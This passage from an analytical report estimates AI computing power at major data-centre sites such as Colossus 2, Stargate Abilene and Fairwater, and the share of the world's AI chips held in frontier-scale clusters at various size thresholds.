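- 200 million W ÷ 2,088 W = about 96,000 GPUs
- 96,000 × 2.53 H100e = about 242,000 H100e

SpaceX later reported in its S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public, that this cluster had approximately 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI takes the 210 MW to be the power of the servers, so the IT power is 210 × 1.14 = 239 MW. The GPUs come to 110,000 × 2.53 = 278,000 H100e. The estimate from the chillers is 13% lower. Added cooling could explain part of the gap, since the cluster started operating around mid-October and SpaceXAI may have installed more chillers after the September image.

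The filing's count of 110,000 GB200s is ambiguous. Strictly, a GB200 is a module with two B200 GPUs, so the count would mean 220,000 GPUs and twice the computing power. Epoch AI finds that companies usually mean single GPUs, and the power figure supports this reading. It implies 1.9 kW of server power per unit, which is about right for one B200 and its share of the server but far too little for two.

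### Colossus 1 and 2 over time

SpaceXAI's first large site, Colossus 1, is also in Memphis, in a former Electrolux factory. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026), conversion work began in April 2024, and the site had 25,000 H100e by 11 August and 100,000 by 2 September. The table shows how both sites grew.

| Date | Site | IT power (MW) | Computing power (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 139 | 100,000 |
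| 17 February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 278 | 200,000 |
| 22 July 2025 | Colossus 1 | 340 | 276,000 |
| 19 October 2025 | Colossus 2 | 239 | 278,000 |
| 6 April 2026 | Colossus 2 | 490 | 556,000 |
| 15 June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 946 | 1,112,000 |
| Late November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |

The figures for Colossus 1 come mostly from Musk's statements, such as his February 2025 breakdown of 150,000 H100s and 50,000 of the similar H200s. When Anthropic rented the whole site in May 2026, it gave the capacity as more than 300 MW and over 220,000 GPUs, which is close to the total of 230,000 from earlier reports.

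Electricity supply gives another check. Memphis Light, Gas and Water, the local utility, had said that a planned substation at Colossus 1 would have a capacity of 150 MW. The Federation of American Scientists inferred from images that a third substation of similar size would supply about the same. The utility had indeed announced another 150 MW for the site, bringing the total to 300 MW.

Epoch AI also lowered its estimate for Colossus 1 from 276,000 to 209,000 H100e in September 2025, when SpaceXAI was replacing chillers with cooling towers, and raised it in November. The chips were presumably still in the building. Such an estimate measures how much computing power the cooling and power supply could support on a given date, so it is suitable for comparison with the operational stock.

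Epoch AI was similarly cautious about Colossus 2. In January 2026 Musk was claiming 1 GW for the site, but satellite images suggested only 350 MW of cooling, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Epoch AI credited the site with only 239 MW at the time because much of the new cooling equipment was unfinished.

The S-1 filing implied at least 830 MW of server power by June, or 946 MW of IT power. Epoch AI calculated separately that the visible cooling could support about 850 MW and the power supply about 900 MW. Cleanview, which tracks energy and data centre projects, counted about 59 gas turbines in satellite images from mid-May and put their capacity at 1.3 GW. The whole facility would need about 1.3 GW to supply 946 MW of IT power at Epoch AI's default PUE of 1.4, which is consistent with Cleanview's estimate.

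The latest increase is less well documented. Epoch AI listed Colossus 2 at 1,112,000 H100e on 27 November 2026 and at 1,475,000 on 30 November, a difference of about 143,000 GPUs. SpaceXAI probably installed these over the previous months rather than in three days, and Epoch AI entered them all at once. At a PUE of 1.4, the new total would need about 1.7 GW, more than the turbines Cleanview counted in May could supply.

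### How far off the estimates can be

Epoch AI has compared the cooling model with other evidence at several sites. In two cases it knew the true cooling capacity, and the model's estimates were nearly perfect. In the rest it used reference values, such as IT power calculated from the number of chips, and the model's estimates were 77% to 118% of those values. Further analysis suggests that an estimate of IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. A site listed at 500 MW would then have an 80% chance of having between about 360 and 700 MW.

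The 77% to 118% range probably understates the model's error. Epoch AI initially found larger errors and adjusted the model using the same reference data, so the comparison shows how well the model fits known cases rather than how well it predicts new ones. Product specifications suggest that real cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's figure, depending on operating conditions, though Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. Epoch AI's calculations for Colossus 1 had produced a range of roughly 200 to 500 MW, according to a Federation of American Scientists report whose author had worked on Epoch AI's satellite annotations.

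An accurate estimate of a building's cooling capacity is not enough to determine its IT power. One Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit supports this estimate, listing a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW. Yet Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) puts the IT power of each building at only 79 MW, well under half the cooling capacity. Google may have installed spare towers, or sized them for more equipment than it has installed so far.

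Misidentifying the equipment causes much larger errors. When Epoch AI first analysed Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it mistook the cooling units for evaporative towers, and its model gave 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. The units were air-cooled condensers, which remove much less heat for the same fan area. Epoch AI later estimated the site's capacity at 450,000 H100e. If the chips there use as much power as those at Microsoft's Atlanta site, they would need about 370 MW, which would make the first estimate roughly four times too high. A smaller error of the same kind might go unnoticed.

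A standard Amazon building can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, but it has no obvious cooling fans outside, so the model does not work on it. Estimates for these sites must rely on permits, company statements and what is known about Amazon's chips. The sites include one of the largest in the database, the New Carlisle campus in Indiana that Amazon runs for Anthropic. Epoch AI expects this building design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in the same space.

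A site's computing power can depend more on which chips it uses than on how much electrical power it has. The table below shows computing power per unit of IT power for several buildings and sites, calculated from Epoch AI's estimates of each.

| Building or site | Start of operation | H100e per MW of IT power |
|---|---|---|
| Google Omaha, Building 1 | April 2024 | 510 |
| Colossus 1, first 100,000 H100e | September 2024 | 720 |
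| OpenAI Stargate Abilene, Building 1 | September 2025 | 1,230 |
| Colossus 2, first cluster | October 2025 | 1,160 |
| Google Omaha, Building 3 | June 2026 (estimated) | 1,410 |

Epoch AI estimates that Google's first and third buildings in Omaha have the same power, but that the third has nearly three times the computing power, because it assumes the third holds newer TPUs. Images of the site would look the same if Google moved older chips into the third building or later replaced those in the first. In June 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the Omaha site had 65,000 H100e in November 2024. By September it had raised that estimate by 35%, to 88,000, probably because it changed its assumptions about the chips.

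Some of these errors cancel out when many sites are added together. If the estimates for 25 equally large sites each had an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and the errors were unrelated, their total would have an 80% chance of being within about 7%. Errors in assumptions about chips do not cancel out, because a wrong assumption about Google's TPUs affects all of Google's sites in the same direction.

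### The largest sites

At the end of November 2026, the same five sites, all in the United States, topped Epoch AI's rankings by IT power and by computing power, though in a different order.

| Site | Chip owner | IT power (MW) | Computing power (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
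| Meta Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

New Carlisle ranks second in electrical power but third in computing power. Its Trainium chips provide about 790 H100e per MW, compared with 1,140 to 1,240 at the other four sites, which mainly use Nvidia GPUs.

Of the five sites, Abilene has the best evidence. Each of its eight buildings has about 50,000 B200-class GPUs and 103 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026). In September 2026 an Oracle executive said that the company had delivered six buildings with 618 MW, or exactly 103 MW each. Epoch AI put the total power per building, including substations and cooling, at 147 MW, after six sources gave figures from 139 to 190 MW.

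The estimated start date for the last two buildings at Abilene, a quarter of the total, is based on a comparison of images. In March 2026, Building 8 looked much as Building 3 had in September 2025, about seven months before Building 3 began operating. Epoch AI therefore assumed that Building 8 would be running by November. Oracle has given no date.

The lower places are less stable. Three days before this ranking, Prometheus was not in the top five, and a Google site in Pryor, Oklahoma, was fifth with 637,000 H100e. Epoch AI had estimated Prometheus at about 760,000 H100e in May, so it must have either lowered that estimate or left the site out for a while, then made another change.

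The ranking also depends on where one draws the boundary of a site. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* reports a ranking that groups several campuses together, with Google's campuses around Omaha and around Columbus, Ohio, in the top two places. SemiAnalysis estimated that the Columbus group has more than 1 GW, of which only about 500 MW is for AI. Epoch AI lists the campuses separately. In its June 2026 data, the Omaha, Papillion and eastern Council Bluffs campuses together had roughly 380,000 H100e, half as much as the largest single site at the time, so they would not have ranked first by AI computing power even as a group.

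### The growth of the record

Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the computing power of the largest site had doubled about every seven months since August 2024. Google's Papillion site was the largest at first, with 80,000 H100e, until Colossus 1 overtook it in September 2024. From June 2025 the lead passed between New Carlisle, Fairwater Atlanta and Prometheus until Colossus 2 took it a year later. The newest estimate for the largest site is 1,475,000 H100e in late November 2026, up from 100,000 in September 2024, which also works out to one doubling every seven months.

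That is faster than the longer trend found by Pilz and colleagues, in which the computing power of leading systems, measured in 16-bit arithmetic, doubled every nine months from 2019 to early 2025. More chips and faster chips contributed about equally to that growth. Electrical power grows more slowly than computing power because newer chips do more computation per watt. The record for IT power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

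A doubling every seven months is about 3.3-fold growth a year, compared with 2.5-fold for the computing power sold each quarter. The biggest sites have therefore probably grown faster than the supply of new chips. Sites already under construction may not sustain this pace. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that Meta's Hyperion would hold the record at the start of 2028 with 3.7 million H100e, below the trend's value of about 5 million. The projection covers only sites in the database, so a project that Epoch AI did not yet know about could close the gap.

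Epoch AI's forecasts for individual sites have also tended to be too early. In November 2025 it expected Colossus 2 to pass 1 GW of total facility power in February 2026 and Abilene to do so in July. It later estimated that Colossus 2 passed that mark around June and Abilene around November, each about four months later than forecast.

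## Calculating the share at different size thresholds

There is no agreed size threshold for a frontier-scale cluster, and the share varies several-fold with the threshold chosen. On 31 March 2026, sites with at least 50,000 H100e had about 23% of the world's operational computing power, while sites with at least 500,000 had about 3%. The tallies below treat each site as a single cluster, so they are upper limits for the sites known at the time.

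### Choosing a threshold

The best-known legal threshold comes from an executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. It required companies to report large computing clusters to the US government. Until the Commerce Department set its own definition, the order applied to clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. In H100-equivalents that is:

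10^20 ÷ (1.979 × 10^15) = about 50,500 H100e

The order allowed either integer or floating-point operations and did not specify the number of bits. An H100 does half as many operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic as in 8-bit, so counting 16-bit operations would raise the threshold to about 101,000 H100s. Nvidia's own 8-bit figure is twice the one used here and would lower the threshold to about 25,000.

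The machines also had to be in a single data centre and share a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. The first condition is stricter than Epoch AI's definition of a site, which can include buildings several kilometres apart. The second was easy to meet, since the network cards in a GB300 rack provide 800 gigabits per second for each GPU. An Ironwood chip has exactly 100, but the order's threshold applied to machines, and a Google server holds several chips.

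The European Union uses a higher threshold. According to interface, a European think tank, the EU's planned "AI Gigafactories" will each have at least 100,000 H100e and are meant for training and deploying frontier models. The EU's smaller AI Factories, for researchers and start-ups, have up to 25,000 H100e.

Fixed thresholds go out of date quickly. A site with 100,000 H100e was the largest in the world in September 2024, but by late November 2026 a site that size would have had only 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2. Epoch AI projected in November 2025 that the largest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100e if trends continued, which is more than any site had a year after the projection. Higher thresholds are useless for earlier dates, because the first site above 250,000 H100e dates from June 2025 and the first above 500,000 from March 2026.

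The threshold could instead move with the largest site, such as a tenth of its computing power. Pilz and colleagues used a similar rule, setting their minimum at 1% of the leading system. A tenth of the largest site was 10,000 H100e in September 2024, 69,000 at the end of March 2026 and 147,500 in late November.

However, a moving threshold depends on the estimate for a single site and can jump suddenly. When Colossus 2 reached 1.1 million H100e in mid-June 2026, the threshold rose from 76,000 to 111,000, and at least five sites fell below it although nothing at those sites had changed.

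### The tally for 31 March 2026

Epoch AI's June 2026 analysis of the largest data centres includes a table of dated estimates for every site in the chart. The tally uses each site's last estimate on or before 31 March. Epoch AI estimates that the world's operational stock on that date was the 20.2 million H100e delivered by the end of 2025.

One row, named "TEST for cooling quantities", has the same dates and values as Google's Omaha site and is evidently left over from testing. Including it would count Omaha's 65,000 H100e twice. Excluding it leaves 31 operating sites.

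| Site size (H100e) | Sites, with computing power in thousands of H100e | Total (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 or more | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle 690 | 690 |
| 250,000 to 500,000 | Meta Prometheus 490; Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta 370; Colossus 1 280; Colossus 2 280; DayOne Nusajaya 280; OpenAI Stargate Abilene 250 | 1,950 |
| 100,000 to 250,000 | Google New Albany 210; Amazon Madison 210; Microsoft Goodyear 210; Meta Temple 170; Microsoft Osmium 150; Google Columbus 140; CoreWeave Denton 130; Alibaba Zhangbei 130 | 1,350 |
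| 50,000 to 100,000 | Google Council Bluffs (East) 92; Google Storey County 89; Google Lancaster 87; Google Papillion 80; Fluidstack Lake Mariner 72; Google Omaha 65; Microsoft SAT40 65; Google Mesa 63; STACK NVA02 61 | 674 |
| Under 50,000 | Google Red Oak 47; Google The Dalles 47; Microsoft SAT14 45; CoreWeave Marble 43; Oracle Batam 40; Vantage TX1 39; Google Pryor (North) 18 | 279 |

The total is 4.94 million H100e, slightly below Epoch AI's figure of 5.2 million for the same date. The gap is too large to be rounding. Colossus 2 gained 278,000 H100e on 6 April, and Epoch AI may have counted them a few days early, which would account for the gap, but this is only a guess.

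### Repeating the tally for later dates

The same table also supports a full count for 11 June 2026, the day Epoch AI published it, but the stock for that date has to be extrapolated. If deliveries kept growing 2.5-fold a year after the end of 2025, about 24.1 million H100e were operational by then.

| Threshold | Sites, 31 March | Million H100e | Share of stock | Sites, 11 June | Million H100e | Share of stock |
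|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 H100e | 24 | 4.66 | 23% | 34 | 7.49 | 31% |
| A tenth of the largest site (69,000, then 76,000) | 20 | 4.41 | 22% | 30 | 7.25 | 30% |
| 100,000 H100e | 15 | 3.99 | 20% | 25 | 6.83 | 28% |
| 250,000 H100e | 7 | 2.64 | 13% | 9 | 4.21 | 17% |
| 500,000 H100e | 1 | 0.69 | 3% | 4 | 2.52 | 10% |
| All listed sites | 31 | 4.94 | 24% | 39 | 7.70 | 32% |

The executive order's threshold of 50,500 H100e gives the same share as 50,000 on both dates, because no site falls between the two. Raising the threshold from 50,000 to 100,000 lowers the share by only about three percentage points, since sites in that range are small compared with the largest ones. The share drops much more at thresholds above 100,000.

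A rougher estimate for late November 2026 is that six sites above 500,000 H100e together had about 5.5 million H100e, or 15% of an operational stock of roughly 37 million. Epoch AI's ranking of 30 November lists five of these sites, and its ranking from three days earlier lists the sixth, Google's Pryor site. Amazon's Madison site in Mississippi may be a seventh, as Epoch AI had expected it to reach 510,000 H100e in September. Including it would raise the share to 16%.

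At lower thresholds, the late-November share depends on how computing power is divided among the 99 listed sites. Sites of at least 100,000 H100e had 81% of the listed total in March and 89% in June. If that range still held in late November, they would have had 37% to 41% of the world's stock, based on the 46% coverage figure. The lower end is more likely because Epoch AI has since added many smaller sites. The same calculation for sites of at least 250,000 H100e gives about 25%.

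### How sensitive the tallies are

Some sites are so close to a threshold that a small error in their estimated size would move them across it. Epoch AI lists Stargate Abilene at 254,674 H100e in March, 2% above the 250,000 threshold. Without Abilene, the share at that threshold would be 12% instead of 13%. Meta's Prometheus was just short of 500,000 H100e, and including it would raise the share at the 500,000 threshold from 3% to 6%.

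Epoch AI expects the true computing power of a record-setting site to be within a factor of 1.3 of its estimate 80% of the time, and that of other sites to be within a factor of 1.5. Four sites have estimates between 250,000 and 280,000 H100e, so errors of that size could easily put any of them below the 250,000 threshold. If all four were below it, the share at that threshold would fall to 8%.

The shares depend just as much on the dates used. Epoch AI's 80% range for its dates is three months either way for record-setting sites and six months for the rest. Colossus 2 expanded on 6 April, and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin started up on 16 April with 450,000 H100e. If both had happened by the end of March, the shares for that date would be 23% at the 100,000 H100e threshold, 17% at 250,000 and 6% at 500,000.

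Fairwater Atlanta was due to double in size on 14 June, and Colossus 2 doubled on 15 June. The two expansions would have raised the share at the 500,000 H100e threshold from 10% to 16% within four days of the tally. A single day's figure is therefore unreliable at high thresholds, and an average over a quarter would be more meaningful.

Later corrections can also change old tallies. Globaia (2026), a group that maps and visualises global data, published a copy of Epoch AI's database dated 4 September. That copy lists 213,000 H20s at Alibaba's Zhangbei site, equivalent to 32,000 H100e, while the June table lists 130,000 H100e. This correction lowers the March share at the 100,000 H100e threshold from 20% to 19%.

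Grouping neighbouring sites, by contrast, raises the share. In March, Google's campuses at Omaha, Papillion and eastern Council Bluffs each had fewer than 100,000 H100e but together had 237,000, and its Columbus and New Albany sites together had 350,000. Counting each group as a single site, as in the ranking reported by Data Center Richness, would raise the March share from 20% to 21% at the 100,000 threshold and from 13% to 15% at 250,000. In June, when both groups exceeded 250,000, it would raise the share at that threshold from 17% to 21%.

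### Coverage over time

Epoch AI's published coverage has tripled in just over a year. The table lists the published percentages and the quantities behind them. The September computing power comes from Globaia's copy, and the December figure is calculated as 46% of the extrapolated stock.

| Date | Sites in the database | Computing power at the sites (million H100e) | World stock (million H100e) | Published coverage |
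|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 November 2025 | 13 | 2.5 | about 15, delivered | about 15% |
| 31 March 2026 | 31 operating | 5.2 | 20.2, operational | 26% |
| 16 September 2026 | 86 | 13.9 | about 31, operational | 44% |
| 3 December 2026 | 99 | about 17 | about 37, operational | 46% |

The December figure of 17 million H100e is consistent with the power at the sites. Epoch AI puts their combined IT power at 15.7 GW, and the five largest average about 1,100 H100e per megawatt. If the other sites have a similar ratio, the total is about 17 million.

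Coverage can rise because owners install chips at listed sites faster than the world's stock grows, or because Epoch AI adds sites that were already running. Only the first means computing power is becoming more concentrated. The published percentages combine both effects, along with corrections to earlier estimates.

New construction contributed little to the rise from 15% to 26%. Epoch AI divided by the delivered stock for November 2025 but by the operational stock for March. Dividing the November figure by that month's operational stock, about 13.6 million H100e, would give 18%. The June table also shows what each site had in November. These amounts add up to 3.1 million H100e, or 23% of the operational stock. The same sites had 24% in March, so they grew only slightly faster than the world's operational stock.

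Construction mattered more between March and September. The site forecasts in the June table add up to 9.8 million H100e in mid-September, or 32% of the stock. The 86 sites in the September database had 13.9 million, or 45% by the same calculation. Growth at the sites already known in June would explain about 8 of the roughly 20 points gained since March, and new entries and corrections the other 13 or so. The 8 points may be an overestimate, because sites often open late. The June table listed New Carlisle's expansion to about 820,000 H100e for 21 June, but it appears in Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* on 19 October.

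This method counts growth at newly added sites as discovery, even where owners installed the chips after March. The alternative is to calculate how much of the March stock the September list would have covered. In Globaia's copy, the 86 sites total 9.1 million H100e on 1 April, or 45% of the stock, so coverage appears not to have risen.

That number is misleadingly high. Globaia's *The Build-out* draws straight lines between the dates of Epoch AI's records, so a site that opens in May appears to be partly running in April. Treating the June table the same way gives about 7 million H100e on 1 April, compared with 4.9 million when each site keeps its last recorded value. When both lists are calculated the same way, the September list had about 30% more computing power than the June list at that date, so its coverage in March would have been about 32%. By this method, discovery and corrections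 account for about 8 points and construction for the other 13.

Either way, comparing the 26% and 44% figures greatly overstates how much more concentrated the world's chips became. Part of the rise in the threshold shares from June to November has the same cause.

Coverage has been much steadier since September. Epoch AI listed 75 sites on 4 August and 86 six weeks later, and added 13 more by the end of November. Over roughly the same period, IT power at the sites rose from 13.3 to 15.7 GW. Coverage rose only two percentage points because the world's stock grew at almost the same rate.

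Epoch AI's change log lists construction progress separately from new entries and revisions. From 19 October to 5 November, construction progress added about 790,000 H100e at seven sites. If deliveries were growing 2.5-fold a year, about 1.6 million H100e would have come into operation worldwide in that time. About half of the new computing power would then have gone to listed sites, which is close to their existing share. The period is short, and a third of the 790,000 comes from Abilene's last two buildings, whose start date is an assumption.

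The labels in the log can also mislead. On 28 October Epoch AI raised its estimate for Abilene from 509,000 to 764,000 H100e and recorded the change as a revision, although it reflected buildings Oracle had already delivered. On 6 November it cut its estimate for Huawei's site in Wuhu, China, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e because it changed its view of which chips were there. The site's estimated power hardly changed.

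### Why coverage differs from the frontier-scale share

The 46% figure includes listed sites of any size. In March, sites below 100,000 H100e had 19% of the listed computing power, and leaving them out lowered the share from 24% to 20%. Sites below 50,000 H100e had 6%, and leaving out only those lowered the share to 23%. Small sites therefore account for a modest part of the difference at low thresholds, but most of it at high ones. The database now also includes some very small sites, such as SpaceXAI's 11,470 H100e cluster in a shared building in Atlanta.

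Missing sites, by contrast, make the calculated share too low. Epoch AI has focused on finding the largest sites and thinks it unlikely that many larger ones exist, although it may have missed a large one outside the United States. The estimates at the 250,000 and 500,000 H100e thresholds therefore probably leave out few sites.

Epoch AI warns that data centres using less than 100 MW are harder to find and could add up to a significant amount. At 1,100 H100e per megawatt of IT power, 100 MW is about 110,000 H100e, or about 85,000 if the 100 MW includes power for cooling. The database is therefore least complete around and below the size that the EU calls a gigafactory, so the shares at 50,000 and 100,000 H100e are more likely to be too low than those at higher thresholds.

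Two of Meta's sites, Los Lunas in New Mexico and Aiken in South Carolina, are not in the June table. By early November, Epoch AI put them at 134,000 and 147,000 H100e. With a world stock of 37 million H100e, adding a missing site of 100,000 would raise the share by only 0.3 percentage points, so it would take nearly 40 such sites to raise it by ten points.

Epoch AI also limits the database, with some exceptions, to data centres that started operating in 2024 or later. Chips delivered before then are a small part of today's stock, but owners can install new accelerators in older buildings. A campus that a hyperscaler opened in 2018 and later filled with GPUs could have more than 100,000 H100e and be missing from the database.

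### Why the interval is so wide

Epoch AI's 90% interval for coverage in December 2026 is 30% to 79%, or from about a third below the central estimate to about 70% above it. Unrelated errors at individual sites largely cancel out, so the main uncertainties come from errors that affect many sites at once and from the estimate of the total world stock of AI chips.

Deployment lag is one of the largest sources of uncertainty. The 46% estimate assumes a one-quarter lag, and it would be 37% with no lag and 58% with a two-quarter lag.

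Errors in the total for the listed sites could widen this range to match the published one. If there was no lag and the sites had 14 million H100e, about a fifth less than estimated, coverage would be 30%. If the lag was two quarters and the sites had 23 million, about a third more than estimated, coverage would be nearly 80%. Errors of that size, shared across sites, are plausible. Corrections cut the estimate for Wuhu by nearly half and the estimate for Zhangbei by three-quarters, and a similar mistake about Google's TPUs would affect more than a dozen sites at once.

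Other errors in the stock estimate add uncertainty, probably more for December than for March, because the makers' own chip counts stop in early 2026. The interval for March should therefore be narrower.

The threshold shares have the same two sources of error, so their intervals should be at least as wide in proportion. Scaling the December interval to the estimate of 37% to 41% for sites of at least 100,000 H100e gives a range of about 25% to 70%. This range does not account for large sites that Epoch AI has not found, which would make the true share higher. Undiscovered sites do not affect coverage in the same way, since it describes only the sites in the database.

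## How much of a large site works as one cluster

Treating each site as one cluster overstates the share of AI chips in frontier-scale clusters, because some sites contain several clusters. A middle estimate is that single clusters of at least 100,000 H100e held 25% of the world's operational stock in late November 2026. Counting each large site as one cluster gives 37%, and the strictest assumptions about networks give 12%.

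Counting a site as several smaller clusters lowers the share only if some of them fall below the threshold. Stargate Abilene has eight buildings of about 127,000 H100e each. If no fast network joined the buildings, the whole campus would still count at a threshold of 100,000 H100e, but none of it would count at 250,000.

### What splits a site

Epoch AI's database records each site's owner, users and power, and the type and number of its chips at each date, but it has no field for networking. Evidence on whether one network connects a site's chips has to come from the operators or from people who have studied their designs.

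Some owners build a separate network for each building or hall. Epoch AI notes that owners sometimes build GPU clusters without the network that the most demanding AI work needs. It cites a SemiAnalysis estimate of 32,000 H100s per building at Microsoft's site in Goodyear, Arizona, where five buildings were apparently complete in December 2024. If each building had its own network, the site would be five clusters of 32,000 H100e, and none would count even at a threshold of 50,000 H100e.

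Mixing chip generations has a milder effect. Colossus 1 has about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s with the same peak speed, and 30,000 newer B200s that are 2.5 times as fast. If a job gave every GPU the same amount of work, the B200s would be idle much of the time, and the site would perform like one with 230,000 H100e instead of 276,000. Leaving out the B200s would reduce that to 200,000. Abilene also has two kinds of chip, B200s and the 100,800 B300s recorded in May 2026, but Epoch AI rates them as equal in 8-bit arithmetic, so a job would lose little by using both.

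Several customers may also share a site. Epoch AI writes that AI companies' deals to rent computing power at a given site are often secret, and it can name users for only 71 of 96 sites. Sharing limits what one customer can do today, but it may leave the network intact. Chips in a shared cluster still count here, because the owner could move the other customers elsewhere and run one job on the whole cluster.

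Halls built only for serving users are harder to judge. Serving needs only small groups of linked chips, so the owner can save money on the network between groups. Satellite images would show the same chillers and substations as at a training hall, and knowing the type of chip would help little, since companies use the same GPUs for both.

### Meta's clusters

Meta has published more about its networks than most owners. In March 2024 it announced two clusters of 24,576 H100s each (Meta, 2024). One used InfiniBand, and the other used Ethernet with RoCE, a protocol that lets a chip read and write another chip's memory directly. Meta's engineers had little experience with either technology at that size. Meta (2024) explained in June that their largest earlier RoCE clusters had about 4,000 GPUs, and that their InfiniBand clusters had up to 16,000 but were separate from the company's production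 systems. They built one of each to compare them.

Meta trained its language model Llama 3 on both clusters, and trained the largest version on the Ethernet one. That documented job ran on a single network and used at most 24,576 chips. It probably used fewer, because Meta keeps spare GPUs in a cluster to restart jobs quickly when hardware fails.

Each cluster fitted into one building, according to ZenML's *Scaling AI Network Infrastructure for Large Language Model Training*, a software company's summary of Meta's account. Even within a building, the connections were uneven. Glenn K. Lockwood's *Meta's H100 clusters*, a researcher's notes, lists eight groups of 3,072 GPUs, with full-speed connections inside each group and a blocking ratio of 7:1 between groups. This ratio normally means that GPUs get about a seventh of their full bandwidth when they all send to other groups at once. It probably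 applies only to the Ethernet cluster, because Meta designed the InfiniBand cluster for full bandwidth throughout.

A large network also needs tuning before it works as one cluster. When Meta first tested its large clusters, GPUs communicated at 10% to 90% of the expected speed, while small clusters reached over 90% without tuning. Engineers rewrote the job scheduler to place chips that communicate heavily close together and improved the routing, after which the large clusters also exceeded 90%. A site with enough cables and switches could therefore fall well short of one cluster's performance in its first months.

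The two clusters held 49,152 H100s, or 14% of the 350,000 that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024. Most of Meta's other clusters were much smaller. In August, Meta (2024) described numerous RoCE clusters, each with thousands of GPUs, and said a typical generative AI job might need tens of thousands of GPUs for several weeks.

Meta then built a cluster of 129,000 H100s. To do so, it had to empty five neighbouring data centres, dig trenches for new fibre and quadruple the network capacity, according to the trade publication Converge Digest. Epoch AI dates a Meta cluster of about 100,000 H100s, probably the same one, to October 2024, citing a Tom's Hardware report that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company was training Llama 4 on more than 100,000 H100s. The 129,000-chip cluster and the two earlier ones, each a large single network, would together have held 51% of the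 planned 350,000 H100s.

The five buildings stood side by side, so Epoch AI's rule of thumb would have counted them as one site before Meta laid the new fibre. Proximity alone is therefore poor evidence that buildings work as one cluster. But the project also shows that an owner can join neighbouring buildings later, at considerable cost and with production work moved elsewhere.

It is less clear how much of Prometheus, Meta's site in Ohio, works as one cluster. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes a cluster that will span several data centre buildings in one region and connect "tens of thousands of GPUs". Epoch AI estimates that the site has 770,000 H100e, equivalent to about 304,000 B200s. Even 100,000 B200s, the upper limit of "tens of thousands", would be only 253,000 H100e, a third of the site. Either the network connects only part of Prometheus or Meta used the phrase loosely.

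The design suggests that Meta intends to join the whole site. It includes backend aggregation, an extra network layer that connects the networks of separate buildings and regions, even where those networks differ in design. Techstrong IT, another trade publication, describes Prometheus as a single AI cluster and gives the layer's capacity as 16 to 48 petabits per second between each pair of regions. If 100,000 GPUs in one region sent data to another at once, each would get 160 to 480 Gb/s, or 20% to 60% of what a GPU in a GB300 rack gets on its own cluster's network. That could support one training job across two regions if engineers kept the heaviest traffic within each region.

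These are design figures for an unfinished cluster. Part of it was already running in New Albany, in tents Meta put up to save time, according to Fierce Network's *To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics*. Meta had not completed the full one-gigawatt cluster when it described the network in February 2026. Its next site, Hyperion in Louisiana, adds nothing to today's share because it is not yet built. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* listed it as under construction in September 2026 and projected 4.1 million H100e for early 2028.

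### Microsoft's Fairwater sites

Microsoft makes the clearest claim that a whole site is one cluster. According to its *Infinite scale* (2025), each Fairwater data centre runs "a single, coherent cluster" of Nvidia Blackwell GPUs. The network has two layers of Ethernet switches and gives each GPU 800 Gb/s, and Microsoft claims it can link hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Glenn K. Lockwood explains that the building has two floors because the optical equipment works only over limited cable lengths, and stacking the racks keeps more GPUs within reach.

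Epoch AI estimates Fairwater Atlanta at 769,000 H100e, or about 304,000 B200s, which fits Microsoft's description. Epoch AI measured only about half that capacity in March 2026, and Microsoft might have put the later GPUs on a separate network. In that case, each half would hold more than 350,000 H100e, so the site would count in full at thresholds of 100,000 and 250,000 H100e but not count at all at 500,000.

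Microsoft also connects its AI sites with a dedicated fibre network, the AI WAN (wide area network). According to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, it lets data centres in different states work on one training job. Alistair Speirs, a general manager at the company, described "a network of sites supporting that one job". *Infinite scale* describes a more modest use, in which Microsoft sends each kind of work to a site that suits it and keeps more GPUs busy. That use would need far less bandwidth than a single synchronised job.

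Neither announcement describes a completed job that used both sites. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, said of training across regions that "nobody's really run into that problem yet" because no one had reached the necessary scale. The Wisconsin site was not yet working when *Infinite scale* appeared, and Epoch AI estimates that it started five months later, in April 2026. The two sites are about 1,070 km apart, according to the coordinates in Epoch AI's older cluster table, so a signal takes at least 5 milliseconds each way.

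### Amazon's New Carlisle campus and Google's TPU sites

The evidence that New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, works as one cluster is weaker. Epoch AI's older table lists Project Rainier, a planned group of 400,000 Trainium2 chips there, as a single cluster, based on a SemiAnalysis report from December 2024. At 1.5 Trainium2 chips per H100e, that is about 267,000 H100e. Epoch AI now estimates 818,000 H100e for the campus, about three times as much.

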